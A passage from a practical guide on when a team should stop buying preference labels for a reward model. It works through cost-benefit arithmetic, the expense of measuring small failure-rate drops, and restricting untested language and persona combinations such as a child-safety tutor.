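The team should stop buying labels when even an optimistic estimate of the next batch's benefit is less than the batch's price. *Skywork-Reward-V2* suggests stopping when another million pairs adds less than about 0.3 points to the average benchmark score. A labelling team can calculate its own threshold. Suppose the next batch covers 20 combinations and costs $2,600, and the combinations it affects receive 5 million requests, with an average harm of 5 cents per failure. Each percentage point off the failure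 rate is worth $2,500, so the batch has to lower the rate by slightly more than one point to cover its price.

Such a small improvement is expensive to measure. By the sample-size formula given earlier, detecting a fall from 20 to 19 percent takes about 24,600 responses before training and another 24,600 after. Human checks at $1.30 each would cost about $64,000, or 25 times the price of the batch. The team can instead use automatic checks that it has compared with human judgements, or look at the trend over several batches.

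If a rare combination could do serious harm, it may be better not to offer it until the team has tested it. Suppose the product gives children who ask for the Slovenian surveyor a Slovenian tutor instead, and the tutor fails 2 percent of the time. Over 2,000 requests, failures fall from 200 to 40, which avoids $8,000 of harm. If each user loses 25 cents' worth of usefulness, the restriction costs $500. The net benefit is $7,500, compared with $4,600 for labelling the surveyor.

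Restrictions also make thorough testing affordable. The child safety level has 200 pairs of languages and personas, and checking 300 responses for each would cost $240,000 at $4 per response. If the team starts by offering that level in only five languages and with four personas, checking the 20 pairs would cost $24,000.

This works best when users choose from a menu. If they can write their own instructions, they can still ask the tutor to answer as a surveyor, so the team has to test for that too. The team should also count requests for combinations it doesn't offer, to help decide which to label next.
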